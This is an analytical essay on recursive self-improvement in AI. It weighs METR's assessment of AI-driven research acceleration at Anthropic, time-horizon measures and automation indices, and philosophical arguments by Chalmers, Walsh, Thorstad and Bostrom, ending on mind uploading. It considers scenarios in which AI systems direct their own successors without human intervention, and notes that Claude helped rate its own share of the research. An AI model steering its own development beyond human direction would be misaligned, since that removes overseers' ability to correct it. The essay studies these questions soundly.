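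## What does computer science ask about self-improving AI?

In 1965, when Good described his loop of machines designing better machines, nobody had a machine to test the idea on. AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, so computer scientists can ask how much of this work the models do and whether using them makes the next model arrive sooner. The companies hold most of the evidence and publish only some of it.

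The answers depend on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Broadly defined, it only requires AI systems to help build better ones, which is already routine. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a narrower definition, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human intervention. Nobody has publicly shown a system that can do this. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI was not yet capable of full recursive self-improvement but might be in the near future.

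### From assistance to a closed loop

Four steps lead from the broad sense to a self-sustaining loop:

1. AI speeds up human researchers, who still choose the questions and check the answers.
2. AI completes whole research tasks that a person has set.
3. AI chooses the research, deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing time.
4. Each generation of AI shortens the time needed to build the next.

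The fourth step would make the process explosive. Whether it happens depends on the returns to each round of design, which Good's argument left open. By November 2026 there was good evidence that AI speeds up researchers, but only patchy evidence that it completes whole research tasks. No company had publicly reported letting an AI system choose what to research, and nobody had shown that the time between generations keeps shrinking.

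### How much faster is the research?

The most thorough study of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

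They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale. Their main result, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

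It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, does not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. The speed-up also began around the time Anthropic's Claude models became able to write code for hours without help. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.8 times its old pace.

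The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its acceleration should end once it reaches its rivals' level.

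The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method. Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors did, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the curve is less steep. 80,000 Hours also reports a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made its researchers take the twofold figure more seriously.

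That reply may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR's team, which saw the evidence before it was redacted, still had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

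Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year's progress look faster by comparison. But benchmark scores can also miss progress. Mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, although AI recently helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years.

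Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

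Even if the employees were right, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If AI made researchers 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of their work and did nothing for the remaining 45 per cent, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half, so the company would move about twice as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise this only to about 2.2 times, because the remaining 45 per cent would still take as long as before.

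Whether the true figure is 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, but METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

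Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The declaration therefore rests partly on a forecast, and Anthropic has not attributed a doubling to any released model.

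### Can AI finish a research task?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares models by the length of task they can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, and that scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. To get around this, METR combined tasks ranging from a second's work to a full day's and timed human experts on them. Its researchers then fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

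A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, not that it can work for only an hour. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that it fell to 27 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. Research usually needs a success rate of at least 80 per cent, and often a much higher one. If a project had ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, and no one corrected mistakes, it would succeed only about 11 per cent of the time.

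METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. But in May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable values above that length. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough tasks that it fails. If it completes nearly all of them, researchers have to extrapolate beyond the data, and one or two lucky results can move the estimate by many hours. METR already had this problem with Opus 4.5, for which it had so little data on long tasks that the upper limit of its estimate exceeded 20 hours. The measure therefore becomes unreliable at lengths far below the weeks or months that much of AI research takes.

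Anthropic tries to measure automation directly. In September 2026 it published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work from start to finish under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped to rate its own role, and nobody outside the company has published a check.

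An AI's share of the work is also different from its share of the progress. One Anthropic researcher told METR that their team had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which one worked. Without Claude, people might never have tested most of those ideas. If AI makes small experiments easier to run and researchers run many more of them, Claude's share of the work rises even when people do as much as before. thezvi quotes a forecaster, Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the curve has to flatten somewhere, and its early rise cannot show how much of the hardest work will be left when it does.

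OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The system is useful, but it does not yet reliably complete tasks without help.

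Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to independent research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has since built stronger models. Still, these cases are the best independent evidence of a gap between carrying out experiments and producing research that experts accept, which automatically graded tests tend to hide.

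### Choosing research and shortening generations

There is no comparable measurement of AI choosing what to research. When OpenAI announced its intern, it said that people still set research priorities. According to McCandlish's post about METR's work, one of the work's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The Anthropic researcher's ten ideas came from people, and Claude tested which of them worked.

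Choosing which research to pursue may be harder to automate than coding. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, which gives developers plenty of feedback for training a model to code. A company that commits months of computing time to one line of research may wait a year to learn whether it chose well, and it will never see what the alternative would have produced. But a system that can run very many small experiments has less need to choose well in advance. METR's researchers also found some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

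An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising as the models improve, so that each generation takes less time than the last. If Anthropic instead stayed at twice its old pace forever, its index would climb in a steeper straight line. 80,000 Hours gives an example of a rising pace, in which Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in one year, the next two years' worth in six months, the next in three months and the next in six weeks. If the intervals kept halving, growth would be hyperbolic, and progress would become infinite two years after the start.

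METR's published figures show the line getting steeper once, around October 2025, which is not enough to tell whether progress is now following a steeper straight line or a curve that keeps bending upwards. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 shortly before METR estimated 1.9. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Those models might be the first sign of a further bend, though both estimates are well within METR's margin of error. METR's researchers think the speed-up itself could be increasing. They saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times and were not confident about this.

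People can also slow the loop deliberately. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). Freedom Bunker reports that the company also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set a minimum length for the fourth step. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, each built with help from the last, and a 90-day wait about four. The intervals could not shrink towards zero as in the hyperbolic example, although each generation might still be a bigger advance than the one before.

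### Walsh's objections

The AI researcher Toby Walsh collected six technical objections in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2017). He doubted that machine intelligence would run away, though he did not deny that machines might one day be more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy addressed each objection in "The Singularity May Be Near", his contribution to the special issue of *Information*. He agreed that a singularity is uncertain but thought it more likely than Walsh did.

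Walsh put most weight on what he called the meta-intelligence argument, that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. He saw no reason to suppose that a program that learns to translate would also learn to invent better learning algorithms. He added that progress in machine learning had been slow and difficult, and that learning programs often stopped improving at a task however much they were adjusted. Later developments have weakened this objection more than his others. The distinction is sound, and it fairly described the specialised programs of 2017. But companies have since built general models that can write machine-learning code as well as translate, and METR attributes most of a near doubling in Anthropic's progress to their use. The objection now holds only in that people still direct the improvement.

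Walsh's "anthropocentric" objection has held up better. Singularity writers often treat human-level intelligence as a tipping point, and Walsh asked why that level should be special when it is only one point on a long scale. The usual reply is that the human level matters because machines that reach it can replace AI researchers. Yet Anthropic's research sped up while its models were still assistants and people still did the most important work. That supports Walsh's doubt about a sharp threshold, but it also counts against his wider conclusion, because it shows that AI can start to speed up AI research before it reaches the human level.

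Walsh also used Vinge's example of a dog to argue that speed alone does not produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is true of a mind that lacks the necessary abilities. The argument is much weaker against a system that already has some of them and works on problems where someone can check the answer, because many fast attempts can then substitute for a good guess. Yampolskiy and Walsh could both cite the Kirgis study as support here, because the agents managed the engineering, where trial and error works, but failed to satisfy the experts on the rest.

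Two further objections concern limits. Physics limits what any computer can do, and computational complexity theory shows that some problems grow harder faster than machines improve. If each added item doubles the work of finding an exact solution, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. Both points are as true now as in 2017, but neither shows that the limits lie close to human ability. Exact solutions are often unnecessary. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played far better than people without solving the game. The remaining objection, that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, is the most serious of the six today and the one economists have studied most closely.

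A newer objection concerns how current systems learn. Nearly all modern AI uses neural networks, and Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that training a network on something new destroys what it learned before. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but the stock of examples grows with everything the system learns. A language model can pick up a task from instructions in its prompt, but this leaves its internal parameters unchanged. Erden adds that the parts of a network are so hard to understand that nobody can modify them separately, as engineers can with the parts of an engine.

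These are real obstacles to a single machine that keeps learning and rewriting itself, which is how many people picture an intelligence explosion. At AI companies, however, engineers use one model to help design and train another. Knowledge passes to the next generation through code, data and research notes, so no model has to update itself. Erden's argument that a network cannot learn from data that does not exist is stronger in principle, but experiments and checked proofs can supply new data. Forgetting may still matter for step three, because a system that forgets each project might never acquire the judgement that people gain from years of research.

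### Putting a number on the singularity

METR's figures describe a rate of progress, but don't show how far away a singularity is. A few researchers have tried to estimate this, or at least the likelihood of a singularity, more directly. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues propose what they call a formal metric. They complain that earlier writers offered only opinions, and try to use Bayes' rule instead, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

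The method starts with nine abilities that AGI would need, among them creativity, learning and noticing interesting problems without being told to. Each begins with a probability of 50 per cent. Lara and colleagues then update the probabilities for seven past successes:

- Deep Blue's win at chess
- a program that learned an Atari game
- AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero
- the poker program Libratus
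- a computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra
- Watson's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

They average the nine results and conclude that the probability that AGI will come about is 83 per cent, but they don't say by when.

The formula is correct, but its result depends mostly on the numbers put into it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. AlphaGo's victory raises the probability of the first ability, combining simple forms of intelligence into higher ones, from 75 to 92.3 per cent. The odds rise from 3:1 to 12:1, so Lara and colleagues must have judged the victory four times as likely if the hypothesis was true. They chose that factor themselves rather than deriving it from data. Engineers might have built a winning Go program whether or not AGI is possible, in which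 case the factor should be close to 1 and the victory proves very little. The list also contains no failures, so the probability could hardly go down.

Averaging the nine probabilities, which gives 83 per cent, is a worse mistake. Six of the abilities end above 92 per cent, two stay at 50 because there was no relevant evidence, and one reaches 60. If AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14 per cent. Since the result depends so heavily on how the figures are combined, the metric has not replaced opinion with measurement.

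In *Large language models: assessment for singularity* (2025), Ishizaki and Sugiyama ask whether existing techniques, such as automatic code generation and training on people's preferences between answers, could be combined into a system that improves itself, and they model how its intelligence might then grow. This approach is more useful than a single number because it identifies parts of the self-improvement loop that researchers can test. But showing that the parts exist does not show that they work well enough together to sustain growth, and a growth model cannot establish how much further improvement each gain would produce.

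METR has started to estimate that rate from real data. Repeated measurements of it would reveal more about a loop than either the 83 per cent or a list of techniques, but they would not measure the distance to a singularity as Eden and others define it. That would require knowing how capable the systems must become before they cause a break in human history, and no benchmark identifies that level.

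## Is there a sound philosophical argument for a singularity?

METR's figures describe existing machines. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) tried to show by argument what later machines would do, including ones that nobody yet knows how to build. He took up Good's argument, which gave no reason to expect that the gains would not shrink, and tried to supply one.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Chalmers's argument is valid, but its soundness is much less certain, mainly because it relies on an assumption about how much a better designer improves the next design.

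### Three premises and a proviso

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI before long.
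2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers cautiously defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon afterwards" as within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

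Each premise starts where the one before it ends, so the conclusion follows. But the conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about a 51 per cent chance.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people decide not to build the next machine or a government forbids it. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters more likely. When he raised the subject at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

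If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the proviso would make the argument trivial, because it would conclude only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers avoids this by counting only obstacles to using an ability, not the lack of one. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, a premise is false, and the proviso doesn't change that. He admits that the line is blurred, since a shortage of resources might keep machines from using their ability or might mean that they never had it. The proviso also makes the conclusion weaker than a forecast, because it could be true even if laws or energy shortages prevented superintelligence forever.

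### Reaching and passing the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result will be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

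In the 2012 symposium on the article, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, answered that he was allowing centuries for emulation. He offered rough guesses of one century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

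Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem for the evolutionary argument. Evolution might produce intelligence on very few planets, and only through extraordinary luck, but anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to produce must live on one of those planets. The fact that it evolved here therefore shows little about the difficulty. In response, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

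The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. Prinz (2012) illustrates the premise with simulated brains that work faster than human ones. But under Chalmers's definitions, speed alone does not count as intelligence, so fast emulations would still need another way to reach AI+.

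Machine learning, by contrast, looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The second premise is more plausible now than in 2010, because companies build their leading models by machine learning and have repeatedly made them more capable by improving the same general method. The premise could still fail if human intelligence were close to a natural limit, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there.

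The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can keep yielding improvements without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise only requires extending a method slightly, far enough to pass the human level. Beyond that, he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, used the theory of computation to argue that superintelligence would have to solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve, and that ordinary computers could never create such a system. Chalmers saw no reason to accept the first claim. If human minds are ordinary computers in this sense, then so are the minds of mice, and ordinary computers can span the whole range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein. They may also be able to go well beyond Einstein.

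### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. In his defense of it, Chalmers calls the first machine of greater than human intelligence AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. If AI₁ can build a machine at least δ more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same, then enough repetitions will lead to superintelligence.

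This reasoning requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and can build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one that scores 121, and the next will score about 133. At this rate, the 49th generation of machines will score more than a hundred times as high as people.

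If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, the score never rises above about 121. The first machine is the same in both cases, so building one machine more intelligent than people would not show which path its successors will follow.

McDermott similarly objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the series must be at least δ more intelligent than the one before. That answers the charge of a logical error, but McDermott could accept the definition and still doubt that anyone will ever build such a series of machines. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

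Chalmers defends the thesis only briefly. He argues that small differences in design ability between people can make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing important. Chalmers also thinks that intelligent designers can avoid dead ends. A process that makes only small changes may get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, but a designer who sees a promising alternative further away can jump straight to it.

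The form of Good's argument does not by itself support its conclusion. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parallel. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, could train a still better teacher, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the pupils' brains limits how far they can improve. Machines that design other machines might escape that limit because they can change the architecture of the next machine, but this is a reason to investigate the proportionality thesis, not evidence for it.

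Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that anyone can measure. Chalmers replaces it with a more specific ability, such as programming. Let G(x) be a system's score for that ability, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x could build. The ability will explode, absent defeaters, if people can build systems that score higher than they do, and if for any two later systems a and b, with a scoring higher than b,

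G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

The argument requires that a system that is twice as good a programmer can build systems that are at least twice as good. This version does not depend on general intelligence, but it needs a further premise, that gains in programming ability also improve scientific research, military power or something else people care about. Without that link, an explosion in programming ability would matter much less. Chalmers calls its possible absence a correlation obstacle and suspects that enough abilities will rise together to overcome it.

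The choice of scale is a harder problem. If each machine scores twice as high as the last on one scale, scores on a logarithmic version of that scale rise by equal amounts, which are a shrinking percentage of the total. The thesis can therefore be true on the first scale and false on the second. Chalmers restricts the argument to scales that match people's intuitive sense of intelligence. That sense comes from comparing people with one another and with animals, so it may offer little guidance about machines far more intelligent than either.

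Chalmers also argues in his reply that even if intelligence levelled off, machines could become very fast and very numerous. He imagines one that achieves in a second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in five years. That machine would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. He does not show that hardware could reach such a speed, and faster thinking alone would not have built the project's uranium plants.

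### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the idea of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow, and gives five reasons to doubt it. As he describes the hypothesis, this growth must continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

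He first argues that very few things grow explosively for long, so a claim that machine intelligence will do so starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. This is a powerful objection to forecasts of an explosion within months. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at eighteen months. Chalmers's timetable requires only a hundredfold gain over thirty years, or about 17 per cent a year, which is slower than the long-sustained improvement in computer chips. That is still a lot to expect of intelligence, and Chalmers has to explain why the growth would last.

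Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and later ones take longer to catch, however good the angler. Economists have measured this effect in several industries. Thorstad stresses that it comes from the problem and not from any weakness in human researchers, and he is right that machines could not abolish it. But in Chalmers's argument the researchers improve too, so the outcome depends on whether each generation's design ability rises faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Thorstad shows that the difficulty probably rises, but not which of the two rises faster.

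The third objection concerns bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole process at most ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. He goes too far when he concludes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. A slow step limits the pace of improvement, but each new machine can still be better than the last. Bottlenecks rule out an explosion in days much more clearly than one that takes decades.

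His fourth objection is that growth eventually meets physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, packing more together makes chips overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Like Walsh's appeal to physics, this objection does not show that the limits lie close to human ability, and Chalmers doubts that they do. Chalmers also counts resource shortages as possible defeaters, so if energy or money ran out, his conditional conclusion could still be true even though there would be no singularity.

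The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

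The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because both games rate players on the Elo scale. Every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether the programs' skill grew linearly or exponentially depends on whether people measure skill by Elo or by odds. This is Chalmers's problem of scale, and it applies to the critic's argument as much as the advocate's. The objection does succeed against anyone who infers explosive intelligence directly from faster chips.

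Thorstad invited his opponents to name a performance measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, which has doubled repeatedly, is now a serious candidate. But Chalmers's argument requires that a given gain in a model's ability produce a proportionate gain in the next model. The trend cannot show this, because companies were also greatly increasing computing power and research spending over the same period.

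Thorstad also argues that the example of Turing is local, because it samples one moment in the history of computing, and a very favourable one, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to argue that such an observation is no evidence that the same returns will continue. His second criticism is that intelligence is not the same as design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed could not design anything themselves. Both criticisms are convincing, and they leave very little positive support for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's article.

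The recent acceleration at Anthropic is better evidence than Turing's career because the machines there help design their successors. But a single increase in pace is also only local evidence, and an explosion would need many generations of such gains.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the speed at which intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the speed is proportional to I ÷ (1/I), or I², which gives the hyperbolic equation with an exponent of 2.

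The mathematics is correct, so the argument depends on whether recalcitrance falls like that. Bostrom supports the assumption with the history of Moore's law, which he reads as a steady doubling of capacity with roughly constant effort. *Against the singularity hypothesis* points out that the effort was far from constant and that doubling the number of transistors does not double intelligence. Thorstad accepts some of Bostrom's other suggestions, such as rapid early improvements to the first brain emulation, but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long enough.

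Thorstad's conclusion became more modest. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions "implausible", while in the published version he calls them "undersupported". The later word fits his arguments better, because he shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established sustained growth and gives good reasons to expect obstacles, but does not show that growth must stop before superintelligence.

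### Doubts about the conclusion

By Chalmers's count, about fifteen of the 26 commentaries endorsed a singularity or at least discussed it sympathetically. About seven rejected it outright, and only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. Some milder sceptics questioned the importance of the conclusion instead.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's argument claimed too little to be interesting. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture also makes societies more capable, so he thought people would reach something like superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which might produce a population of geniuses but not a gap as large as the one between a mouse and a person. For Hanson to be right, cultural progress would have to become enormously faster, and according to Chalmers,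 Hanson gave no argument that it would.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will reflect human concerns. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least track something people care about, so an explosion in intelligence by that measure would still matter.

Jesse Prinz based his doubt on the possibility that people are living in a simulation. If superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they may run many simulated worlds, possibly including ours, and they might destroy humanity before it created a rival to them. Chalmers thought that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their makers. Even if Prinz were right, the catastrophe would be a defeater, so it would not affect the conditional conclusion.

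### Must the machines be able to think?

Two older objections to AI concern the nature of thought. Philosophers often mention them together, but they threaten different parts of the argument.

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and hands back answers so good that the people outside believe a Chinese speaker wrote them, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise run a program perfectly without understanding anything, and he applied the same doubt to a computer that emulates a human brain.

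Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but his argument for a singularity does not depend on that. He stipulates that intelligence means behaviour and the disposition to behave in certain ways. The man in Searle's room gives excellent answers, which is all the argument requires. If a machine produces a better chip design or learning algorithm, the next machine will benefit whether or not the first one understood its work. A singularity defined by capability can therefore happen without understanding or consciousness. Both would still matter for whether machines have moral status and whether the result would be good.

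Dreyfus's objection is about what machines can do, so a behavioural definition of intelligence does not answer it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that human skill is not a matter of following explicit rules, and that computers that only manipulate symbols by such rules would never reproduce it. If no possible machine could reproduce human skill, the first premise would be false. But Chalmers points out that Dreyfus accepted the brain might work by other mechanical processes, such as networks of simple connected units, and that engineers could build machines of that kind.

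The history of AI has supported both men to some extent. Systems built from explicit rules ran into the difficulties that Dreyfus described, and today's leading models are neural networks that learn from examples. His criticism applies more to rule-based AI than to AI in general.

Three of the symposium's sceptics named other things that machines might lack. As Chalmers summarises them, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that designers could give a machine a body and place it among other intelligent systems. If intelligence requires understanding, the argument can be about machines that understand more and build successors that understand more still. This works as long as engineers can supply and improve the missing ingredient. An opponent would have to show that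 they can't, and Chalmers found no such argument in the three commentaries.

### Could people survive uploading?

If superintelligence arrives, Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans: extinction, isolation from the machines, life as their inferiors, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He prefers integration. Because biological brains are slow, he expects it would eventually require uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Uploading raises the questions of whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

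Biological theorists such as Searle hold that only living tissue can produce consciousness. Functionalists such as Dennett and Chalmers hold that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects, whatever the material. Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that work exactly the same way. The person behaves normally throughout. Consciousness might vanish at a single replacement, fade while the person keeps insisting nothing has changed, or remain. Chalmers finds the first two options very hard to believe, though he concedes in his reply that they are logically possible.

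A conscious upload might still be a new person with someone else's memories. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive over time:

- Biological theories require the same brain or living body, so uploading that destroys the brain is death.
- Psychological theories require continuity of memory and other mental states, so an upload could be the same person.
- Closest-continuer theories identify the person with whichever later being continues them most closely. An upload would then qualify only if the original brain no longer existed.
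- On the further-fact view, someone could know everything about the physical and mental states involved and still not know whether the person survived.
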